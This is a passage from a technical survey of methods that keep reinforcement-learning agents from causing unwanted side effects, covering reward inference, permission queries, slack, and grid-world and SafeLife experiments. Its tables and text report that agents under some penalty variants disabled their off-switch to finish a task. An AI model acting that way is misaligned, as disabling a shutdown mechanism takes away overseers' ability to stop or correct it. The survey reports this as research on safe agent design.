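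Methods that relax the second assumption tend to depend on the fourth and fifth, that users notice side effects, report them correctly and keep doing so. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people requires a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping. If the losses that adjust Overman and Bayati's moving weight come from user reports, the user must keep reporting them. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, a hundred steps without a report lower the weight by 5, whether the robot did no damage or the user stopped checking for it.

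## Theory of inferring or asking what the user minds

The methods in this family gather information about the people they protect, which a penalty for change does not need. One source is the reward that the designer has already written.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer called Alice who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so her reward favours speed and makes grass worse than dirt. It gives lava an arbitrary value because she never thought about it, so if the robot comes across lava, it may drive straight in.

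The paper calls the written reward a proxy and mainly assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Alice's proxy is therefore good evidence about grass and dirt, which she considered, and no evidence about lava. People interpret speech in a similar way. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

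To make this precise, the paper describes each route by its features φ, which count things such as steps taken and rugs crossed. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a route earns w · φ. Let w* be the true reward and w̃ the proxy, and let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

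P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(κ · w* · φ̃)

where κ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards (the paper calls it β). Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(κ · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of exp(κ · w · φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ stands for the features that each proxy leads to. Computing Z(w) is slow because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. As a shortcut, the robot can work out how it would behave under the actual proxy, treat this behaviour as if someone had demonstrated it κ times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer a reward from demonstrations.

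Suppose the designer of the box-pushing robot tested it in a room without rugs and wrote a reward of −1 per step. Every possible weight on rugs explains this proxy reward equally well, so the robot's belief about rugs doesn't change. Suppose it assigns equal probability to crossing a rug being worth −10, 0 or +10 to the owner. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised its average reward would cross the rug in 4 steps instead of going round it in 6.

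Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. The robot draws a sample of rewards from its belief and picks the route with the best worst case. Crossing the rug could be worth as little as −14, while going round is always worth −6, so the robot goes round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also considers subtracting a multiple of the variance. The variance of the three rug values is about 67, so a multiplier of 0.1 would lower the value of crossing from −4 to −10.7.

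Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because shifting the zero of a feature can change which route looks safest. Giving the starting state a value of zero under every sampled reward makes the robot stay put when uncertainty about the reward is high. Giving the average features seen in training a value of zero makes it stick to familiar behaviour. The second option did best in the paper's preliminary tests. The method therefore still needs something like the baseline of an impact penalty, although here it affects only how the robot handles uncertainty.

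The main tests used a grid world called Lavaland, with no lava in the training maps and 5% lava in the test maps. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. In a harder version, it received only 50 noisy numbers per cell and had no lava feature. It still avoided lava well if the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse if the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

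The robot also avoids anything good that is new to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions to tell gold from lava.

#### What the method assumes about the designer

Inverse reward design moves the burden of noticing side effects from the user to the designer. Suppose the test room did contain the rug, and the designer could have written either the plain reward or one that sends the robot round. The designer wrote the plain reward, and the robot crossed. If the dirt is really as bad as *p* extra steps, the probability of this choice is

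1 / (1 + exp(κ(p − 2)))

Suppose the robot initially thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1 or 10. After the test, it gives *p* = 10 a probability of about 1 in 2,200 if κ is 1, but still 37% if κ is 0.1. The robot can't distinguish a designer who overlooked the dirt from one who didn't mind it. If the designer overlooked it, the robot wrongly infers that they didn't mind, and the more it trusts the designer, the more confidently it does so.

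*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes the agent also knows which rewards the designer was choosing among and how an agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designer error is simple. It leaves out systematic biases, such as a habit of forgetting about floors, and they had not yet tested it on people. The true reward must also be among those the robot considers. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighting of those values would match what Alice wants.

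Even with a perfect designer, a robot could not learn from the proxy how owners differ. The owner of the heirloom and the owner of the worn-out hall rug buy robots with the same proxy, so both robots infer the same thing and take the same detour.

### Preferences in the state of a room

A robot can learn about a particular owner's preferences by looking around the house. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have usually been acting in a place for some time before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, the occupants have probably taken care not to break it.

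Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers everything the occupant might have done before the robot arrived. Let s₀ be the state the robot finds and T the number of steps the occupant has been acting. For a possible reward w, the probability of finding s₀ is

p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(s₋T) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; w) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over every history of T steps that ends in s₀, and the product runs over the steps in that history. P is the chance that an action leads from one state to the next, and π is the chance that an occupant with reward w chooses the action. The occupant can make mistakes, choosing close to randomly when the options are about equally good and almost always choosing the best option when it is much better than the rest.

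The robot then looks for the w that makes s₀ most likely:

ŵ = argmax over w of ln p(s₀ | w)

The robot starts with a guess at w and simulates the histories that could have produced the room's current state. For each history, it works out how to adjust w to make that history more likely, then averages the adjustments, giving more weight to the more probable histories. It repeats this until w settles. The calculation can also include a prior belief about w. The robot then adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the stated one and plans with the total.

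#### When an untouched object shows care

Suppose the occupant regularly crosses the room with the rug and, like the robot, can walk over it in 4 steps or around it in 6. If the occupant treats each trip as a separate choice, the model gives the probability of going round as

1 / (1 + exp(2 − p))

This probability is 0.27 for an occupant with *p* = 1 and 0.9997 for one with *p* = 10. A rug that is still clean after one trip is therefore nearly four times as likely under *p* = 10 as under *p* = 1, and after five trips it is about 700 times as likely. The clean rug is evidence that the occupant minds dirt on it, because someone who didn't mind would probably have walked on it by now.

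If the rug is in a corner that the occupant never needs to cross, it stays clean whatever *p* is. Both explanations are then equally likely, so the clean rug is not evidence for either. Shah and colleagues built a test room with this problem, where a vase was far from the occupant's route but directly in the robot's way. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase.

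The vase's condition didn't show that the occupant was indifferent, but the algorithm settles on a single best estimate of the reward, which doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from indifference. A robot that kept the full range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them, as in inverse reward design, would have had a reason to go around the vase. Shah and colleagues wrote a version that samples from the range, but found it relatively noisy and slow.

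In the same test, the robot avoided breaking the vase when it did not know where the occupant had started. It had to consider starting points from which the shortest route would have broken the vase. An occupant who did not care about the vase would probably have taken that route, so the intact vase was evidence that the occupant cared. Uncertainty about the past can therefore make the inference safer.

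An object that looks untouched is also uninformative if contact would leave no trace. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet, from which a robot can reasonably infer that it should keep off too. This inference works only if the carpet would show footprints. In the main example by Shah and colleagues, the carpets don't show footprints, so the room would look the same whether the occupant avoided them or walked on them every day.

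#### Changes the occupant wants

This approach can also recognise a change that people welcome, which an impact penalty generally cannot. In one test, a toy train needs a fresh battery every ten steps. The robot finds the train running and one of two batteries missing, and infers that the occupant is willing to use up batteries to keep the train going. Its stated task is only to reach a door, but it also delivers the remaining battery to the train. Relative reachability penalises using the battery, so an agent with that penalty lets the train stop.

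In another test, the robot finds two apples in a basket beside some apple trees and starts harvesting apples without any stated reward. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since the robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one it was given. The inferred reward also conflicts with the task reward, because it usually favours keeping the room as it is while the task requires changing something. Someone must decide how much weight each gets. They suggest separating the occupant's own errands from rules such as "don't break vases", so that the robot adopts only the rules, or having the robot report the conflict and ask.

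#### What the method assumes about the occupant

Instead of assuming that the existing world is acceptable, the algorithm assumes more specifically that a nearly rational person made it this way. That assumption fails if a dog or a previous tenant dirtied the rug. Unless the robot's model of the room includes the dog, the robot can only explain the dirt by inferring that the occupant walked on the rug and didn't mind. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, which would also help with the assumption that one user represents everyone. They give the counterexample of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the method would not infer that people want to keep it.

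The robot also has to guess how long the occupant has been acting. If its guess is too short, it learns little, because a couple of actions could serve many goals. If its guess is too long, it still tends to learn correctly what not to do, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that the occupant is careful with it. But it may miss what the occupant wants done, because if it thinks the occupant picked only two apples in 100 steps, it will infer that the occupant doesn't want apples very much.

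The original version needs a complete model of how the room works and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned components that simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, the agent could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it perfectly. Learning from a real room is harder because people don't arrange rooms perfectly.

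### Asking about the changes that matter

A direct question can settle what the state of a room leaves open. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world by features such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a box, and sort them into three groups:

- Free features, which the agent knows it may change
- Locked features, which it knows it must not change
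- Unknown features, which it has not asked about

The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. To find the best policy under this rule, it solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that has efficient solution methods:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed

Here r is the task reward and x(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action a in state s. Further constraints keep these numbers consistent with how the world works. The resulting policy changes nothing without permission, but it may be very slow, so the agent can ask questions to find a faster one.

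#### Choosing the question

Zhang and colleagues say that asking about every feature would be unbearably tedious for the user. In the 2018 version, the agent may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. It first discards any feature that no best plan would change, whatever the user answered. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and slower ones involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. The building also has a third box and another door, but no best route would disturb them, so the robot never asks about them.

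From the features that remain, the agent chooses a question by minimax regret. Regret is how much worse the agent does than it could have done with a different question. For each possible question, the agent finds the situation in which its regret would be greatest. It then asks the question for which this maximum is smallest:

MR(q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(q, π′)]

MR(q) is the maximum regret of question q. Each π′ is a policy that changes at most k unknown features and would be best under some set of permissions. V(π′) is its task reward, and V(q, π′) is the highest task reward the agent could get after asking q if the only unknown features it may change are those that π′ changes.

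In a larger room, the robot can reach its goal in 4 steps by crossing a rug, in 7 by moving a chair, or in 10 without disturbing anything. It may ask the owner about either the rug or the chair, but not both. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed it to move the chair, so it walks 10 steps instead of 7 and its regret is 3. If it asks about the chair, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed it to cross the rug. Its regret is then 6, so it asks about the rug instead.

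The calculation does not include how likely the owner is to agree. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner says yes about the rug and a 90% chance for the chair. On average, asking about the rug saves 0.06 steps and asking about the chair saves 2.7, but minimax regret still selects the rug. It is a sensible rule for an agent that knows nothing about its user, but an agent that can estimate how likely each answer is should use those estimates.

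Permissions can also be more detailed. For example, a door could be revertible, so the robot may open it as long as it closes it again by the end. This deals with the front door that gave the stepwise baseline trouble, because the robot shuts the door based on the owner's answer rather than a comparison with inaction. In one of the paper's tests, the robot didn't ask whether it could leave a door open. Closing the door took only one extra step, so asking about the carpet was more useful.

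#### Starting without a safe policy

Sometimes every route changes something the agent has no permission to change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) handles this case without using minimax regret. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it has permission for a complete route or has proved that no permitted route exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. It keeps the number of questions down by estimating the probability that each feature is free.

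Suppose both routes to the goal go through a door, after which one crosses a rug and the other moves a chair. The user has a 50% chance of allowing the door, and a 60% chance each of allowing the rug and the chair. If the robot asks about the door first, a no ends the search at once, since both routes need it. After a yes, the robot asks about the rug and, only if the user refuses, about the chair. The average number of questions is

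0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

If the robot starts with the rug because a yes is more likely, the average rises to 2.24.

The best order takes too long to compute when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues score each feature by how much progress either answer would make:

score = P(free) × (share of blocking sets it belongs to) + P(locked) × (share of routes that need it)

A blocking set is a group of features that would close every route if the user locked them all, with no unnecessary features in the group. The two blocking sets here are the door alone and the rug with the chair. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the rug and chair each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door first. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, a robot using this rule or a slower variant asked close to the fewest possible questions.

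#### What the questions assume about the user

Both versions rely on users to answer correctly, and the 2020 paper states that the user must understand the features, which may require more than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues mention an open door through which a cat can escape. If the robot asks whether it may leave the door open, the user has to think of the cat. The user's answer is also the cat's only protection, unless the robot has a separate feature for the cat's whereabouts.

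The methods treat each feature as independent, so a user who refuses to let the robot move one box may have to refuse again for the next. They also assume that a single user decides, and the 2020 paper leaves the case of several users to future work.

A yes-or-no answer also can't show how much the user minds a side effect. The agent will take any number of extra steps to avoid dirtying a locked rug, and none to avoid dirtying a free one. Suppose the robot asks whether it may dirty the heirloom rug, without mentioning how many extra steps a refusal could add. The owner would probably refuse, and the robot would then take a 40-step detour if it had to, even though this owner thinks the dirt is only as bad as 10 extra steps.

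### Ranking the task first and allowing a slack

*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) describes an agent that puts its task first and avoiding side effects second. The user sets the slack, δ, which is the most task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects.

The formal model is a lexicographic MDP, which ranks several rewards in order of priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced a version with slack because a strict order can be too rigid. In their example, safety ranks above cost, so a strict order would forbid even a tiny risk that saved a great deal of money. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose to rank the task first, which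 the model does not require.

For side effects, the model is

⟨S, A, T, [R₁, R₂], o₁ ≻ o₂, δ⟩

S, A and T are the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. R₁ is the task reward and R₂ is the penalty for side effects. The expression o₁ ≻ o₂ means the task has priority, and δ is the slack.

The agent solves the problem in two passes. In the first, it ignores side effects and computes Q₁(s, a), the most task reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. It then keeps only the actions that lose little:

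A₂(s) = {a : max over a′ of Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ}

In the second pass, it chooses among these actions to minimize the expected side-effect penalty. The factor 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, keeps small losses at many steps from adding up to more than δ. It also makes the rule strict enough to rule out the two-step detour around the rug, because with δ at 2 and γ at 0.95, no single action may lose more than 0.1. The arithmetic is simpler if the slack applies to the whole route, so that the robot may take any route at most δ steps longer than the shortest.

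#### Estimating the slack

A user may not know how much slack the agent needs. Once the agent has learned which actions cause side effects, it can calculate the minimum:

1. Set δ to infinity.
2. Find the best policy for the task with every action allowed, and record its expected reward V.
3. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
4. If the agent can still complete the task, find the best remaining policy and record its expected reward V̂.
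5. Set δ to |V − V̂|. If the agent cannot complete the task, leave δ at infinity.

In the room with the rug, V is −4 and V̂ is −6, so the minimum slack is 2. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that no smaller slack is enough. Policies without side effects earn at most V̂, so a smaller slack excludes all of them, while a slack of exactly |V − V̂| allows the best one. If the user allows a slack of only 1, the agent will therefore dirty the rug.

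With one rug in the room, a user can set the slack equal to *p*. The owner of the worn-out hall rug allows 1 extra step, so the robot crosses the rug. The owner of the heirloom allows 10, so the robot takes the 2-step detour but would not take one that adds 36 steps. Both owners get what they want, and neither has to choose a penalty weight to convert dirt into steps.

A slack applies to the whole task, however, and the agent will use all of it for the slightest reduction in side effects. If the heirloom's owner also has a cheap doormat, a robot with a slack of 10 will go up to 10 steps out of its way to keep the doormat clean. Saisubramanian and colleagues recognise this problem and give an example in which giving up a quarter of the task's value leaves a side-effect penalty of only 3, and giving up half removes the penalty. Many users would accept the small penalty, but an agent allowed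 to give up half the value will do so.

#### What the agent must learn first

The agent starts with no knowledge of side effects and learns R₂ from exploration or from people. People can give exact penalties, approve or reject actions, correct the agent, or demonstrate the task. A statistical model extends this feedback to situations nobody has judged. With most of these formats, the agent applies the same fixed penalty to everything the user rejects, so it treats a smudge as being as bad as a ruined carpet.

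The method needs the harm to appear immediately after the action that causes it, so delayed effects such as the falling vase are a problem here too. The robot's description of the world must also include whatever makes the action harmful. A robot that does not record what kind of floor it is on cannot learn to keep off rugs, however much feedback its owner gives.

### When every route causes damage

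If the rug runs from wall to wall, the agent in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues asks whether it may dirty the rug and stops if the answer is no. The agent of Saisubramanian and colleagues instead estimates an infinite slack, so the user has to choose a finite value, and the agent delivers the box with as little damage as that slack allows. In their experiments with unavoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost, because avoidable cases had usually needed no more than that.

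A robot that stops treats a refusal as absolute, as if no delivery could be worth a dirty rug, while one that carries on treats failing to deliver the box as worse than any dirt it could cause. A delivery that again earns 20 and takes 4 steps is worthwhile only if *p* is below 16. Stopping is therefore right for an owner who thinks the dirt is as bad as 50 steps, and carrying on is right for the heirloom's owner, whose *p* is 10.

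Mistakes are also easier for the owner to notice and correct when the robot stops than when it carries on. If it stops, the owner finds no box, is told why, and can withdraw the refusal. If it carries on, the box arrives and the owner may not notice the dirt until much later, if at all, so this policy depends more on the assumption that users notice and report side effects. But stopping is harmless only if the robot can ask before it begins, and a car already on the motorway can't.

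In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that users may accept a system as it is once they learn that a side effect is unavoidable. Researchers can test this claim by surveying users. The user may also be able to remove the problem by rolling up the rug, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping.

Of the four approaches, only the one with slack explicitly excludes safety-critical side effects. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues list no such restriction for inverse reward design, inference from the state of the world or the querying methods, but they say that work in this area generally addresses less severe harm. They consider inverse reward design better suited to safety-critical side effects than to minor ones, because changing a deployed system's reward can create new risks, and only serious harm justifies the retesting this requires.

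The querying methods come closest to a guarantee, because the agent never deliberately changes a feature without permission. This protects a pedestrian in the road, for example, only if the agent's features include the pedestrian and its model correctly predicts each action's effects.

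## Simulation experiments with penalties

Most tests of side-effect penalties take place in grid worlds, which are small rooms divided into squares. The agent learns from the task reward and the penalty, while a second score, hidden from the agent, records whether it did any damage. No people take part, and the experimenter decides what counts as damage, so these experiments can show whether a penalty changes behaviour as its designers intended, but not whether people want that behaviour.

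### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability, AUP's measure and the simpler unreachability penalty in three rooms, each designed to reveal an unwanted behaviour that a badly designed penalty can cause. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward from each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes (attempts at the task) and made no random moves in the last 1,000. A score hidden from the agent was 1 for the best behaviour and 0 for that unwanted behaviour.

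In the sushi room, the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the diner's sushi off the conveyor belt. With no penalty it scored 0.8, so it left the sushi alone most of the time. Relative reachability and AUP with the starting-state baseline both did worse than no penalty, scoring 0 because the agent took the sushi. With either inaction baseline, the score was close to 1.

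The unreachability penalty passed even with the starting-state baseline, but only because it had no effect. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum on both routes.

In the second room, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves plenty of time for offsetting. Relative reachability scored 0 when it used inaction from the start as the baseline and discounted distant states, because the agent put the vase back. It passed without the discount. Lifting the vase is reversible, so the undiscounted measure did not penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset. The starting-state and stepwise baselines passed with every measure.

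In the third room, a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent could later push it back. The unreachability penalty failed here with all three baselines. Even after pushing the box back, the agent would be standing on the other side of it, so neither route allows a return to the exact starting state and both receive the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and AUP passed with all three baselines because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable than a box on the right.

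These scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. Someone building a household robot has no hidden score to consult. The results show how well each penalty can do when the person choosing the weight already knows what the damage looks like.

### Five rooms for AUP

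Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five rooms. Two repeat the box and the vase on the belt. In the other three, the agent should avoid bumping into a person pacing across its path, leave an off-switch alone, and let a moving pallet reach the person waiting for it. The agent gets 1 point for completing the task and a hidden penalty of 2 for causing the side effect, so doing both scores −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

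The full version of AUP used the stepwise baseline, penalised gains as well as losses, and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. Each of the other versions differed from it in one respect.

| Agent | Box | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
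| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability failed in two of the five rooms. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to counting only losses, not to the idea of reachability, and they expect it would pass all five rooms if it used AUP's choices for both. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same effect of counting only losses in their own off-switch test. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted gains too.

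The results in the off-switch room show how much the full version depends on its perfect model. The model-free version cannot run rollouts, and it disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. At weights that high, an AUP agent cannot reach a goal.

The off-switch test also reflects the experimenters' values. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, and Turner and colleagues counted leaving the task unfinished as a success because they care about keeping agents correctable. An owner whose robot switched itself off before finishing its task might disagree.

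AUP was fairly sensitive to its settings. The default weight was 0.67, and in the box room the side effect returned at smaller weights. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that this procedure might skip the safe range, but it seems to work in these rooms. AUP performed best in the box room with a discount factor of about 0.996. Much lower values led to large penalties for ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on what was right next to the agent.

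### Future tasks and a room full of coins

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for their future-task reward without using the hidden score, taking the highest weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward. A designer could do this with a real robot, so these results are more realistic than those from 2018. The rule assumes that the user cares about finishing the task but hardly about speed, so it suits the owner of the heirloom rug better than the owner of the worn-out one.

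The experiments reuse the sushi and the box, and place a vase on the shortest path to a goal. In two new rooms, two or three boxes stand between the agent and the same number of coins. The agent reaches the coins faster if it pushes the boxes against the walls, where they get stuck. Each coin disappears when collected, so no run can avoid irreversible changes altogether. The table gives the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode.

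| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For keeping the starting state reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

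The reward for keeping the starting state reachable protected the vase but not the boxes in the coin rooms. Picking up the first coin made the starting state permanently unreachable, so after that the agent lost no reward by jamming the boxes. The future-task reward continued to work there because many future tasks involve a box that can still move. As the theory predicted, the agent trained with this reward left the diner's sushi alone only when the reward included the reference agent.

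The exact method calculates the distance to every goal, and with three boxes it ran out of memory. A small neural network replaced it, estimating those distances from a sample of states the agent has visited. With this network, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in the three-coin room. That is a third as many as an agent with no added reward caused, but still high for a puzzle on a small grid.

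The tests don't settle which baseline is best, because they cover only the problems their designers thought to include. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability passed every room in 2018, and so did the full version of AUP in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Yet the 2020 paper recommends inaction from the start as the baseline because of the open front door, a case that none of the test rooms includes. The 2020 tests also leave out the belt from which the agent rescues a vase, where relative reachability had failed with the recommended baseline and a discount.

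### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a larger test in which a program generates the levels. Its rules come from Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Under these rules, removing even one cell may make a whole pattern collapse or spread.

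The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each cell it creates on a blue goal square, 1 for each red cell it removes, and 1 for reaching the exit. Green patterns are worth no points, but they are fragile and often lie in the agent's way. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new cells at random.

The hidden score measures damage to the green patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley run the level for as long as the agent was active, once with the agent and once without, and then let each version continue for another 1,000 steps. They average where the green cells are in each version, because two runs with a spawner never match cell for cell, and calculate the least work needed to turn one averaged arrangement into the other. Moving a cell *x* squares counts as tanh(*x*/5), which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, while a missing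 or extra cell counts as 1. The score resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of likely futures, but Wainwright and Eckersley use it only to evaluate the agent, not to train it.

Wainwright and Eckersley insist on that separation. A penalty used in training must not single out any colour, because anyone could train an agent to spare green cells by penalising it for touching them.

Agents trained without a penalty got steadily better at the task but not much safer. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as they made fewer clumsy moves, and then levelled off. In many levels, the quickest route goes through the green cells.

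Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels without spawners, a weight of 1 gave the best balance, though the agents were still quite unsafe, and larger weights stopped them from finishing. In levels with spawners, the penalty did much more harm than good. New cells kept appearing, the agent was penalized for all of them, and these penalties outweighed the task reward. Such an agent gets a higher total reward by destroying a spawner than by letting it run, which is the same problem as in the stolen sushi example.

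### AUP with one learned auxiliary reward

The version of AUP from the small rooms could not run in SafeLife. A grid world has dozens of states and a SafeLife level has billions, so no table can hold a value for each. Turner and colleagues trained their agent in three stages instead:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each view into a single number, and that number becomes the auxiliary reward.
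2. For the next million steps, a second network learns how much of this auxiliary reward the agent could collect after each action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learns the task while paying a penalty whenever its action changes that amount compared with a no-op. The weight rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces the full penalty too early learns to stand still.

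The auxiliary reward was not chosen to protect green cells, and the number it tracks has no obvious meaning. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
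| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

The fourth result is the most impressive, because the simple penalty on changed cells usually earned no reward there. AUP also finished those levels in about two-thirds of the time. It did worst in the crowded levels, where it earned less than the agent without a penalty, took about 780 steps per episode instead of 472, and still did nearly two-thirds as much damage.

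In the three tasks without spawners, the simple penalty avoided side effects about as well as AUP or better, but it always earned less reward. This makes sense because only the agent changes anything in those levels. AUP's advantages are that it handles environments that change on their own and lets an agent push a crate aside when the agent can easily push it back.

Wainwright and Eckersley had found a trade-off between safety and performance, so it is odd that AUP sometimes got more reward than the agent without a penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn the task. If so, an agent that had already learned the task perfectly would not benefit in this way, and avoiding damage would again reduce its reward.

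There are other reasons for caution. Each agent was tested on the same eight levels it trained on, and side effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew. At a penalty weight of 0.5 the agent became more timid, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results, although more of them had helped in the small rooms, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. If preserving the ability to reach many goals protects the green cells, extra goals should have done no harm, so the result may depend more on how well the networks learn than the theory suggests. Replacing the autoencoder with a random formula cut side effects by 48% near spawners but made little difference in the other tasks.

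They also left out the SafeLife levels that would best test the theory. In these, the agent has to cross either a fragile green pattern or a yellow one that soon grows back. A good penalty should make it cross the yellow one. That preference is Wainwright and Eckersley's own. They designed the score to fit human intuition without asking anyone, though most people would probably agree with them about patterns that grow back.

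### Rewarding the agent for what others can still do

AUP and relative reachability preserve what the agent itself can do, which is a poor guide when other people have different abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for the future returns of whoever uses the place next. While the task continues, the agent's reward is

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′)

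and on the step that ends the task it is

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here r₁ is the task reward, s′ is the state that the agent's action leads to, and γ is the discount factor. The numbers α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's count. F(s′) summarises how well others could do from the state the agent leaves behind. If V(s′) is the return that someone could expect from there, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right description of their future, F can take three forms:

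- Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average return
- min V(s′), the worst return among those with any chance of being right
- Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), which compares each return with the one from the starting state s₀ and gives no credit for improvements

The main test used the first form, with both coefficients set to 1, in a kitchen where every action reduces the reward by 1. The agent cooks, and then someone else does. In the salad task, an open fridge spoils the remaining food. In the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy, so the kitchen needs two steps of disinfecting instead of one step of cleaning. In the salt task, the next cook is shorter than the agent. In the cookie task, the next cook needs a hot oven. The table lists the agent's extra steps and then the next cook's, compared with what each would need starting from the original kitchen. The middle column shows results for the future-task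 reward without its reference agent.

| Task | No added reward | Agent's own future tasks | Next cook's returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

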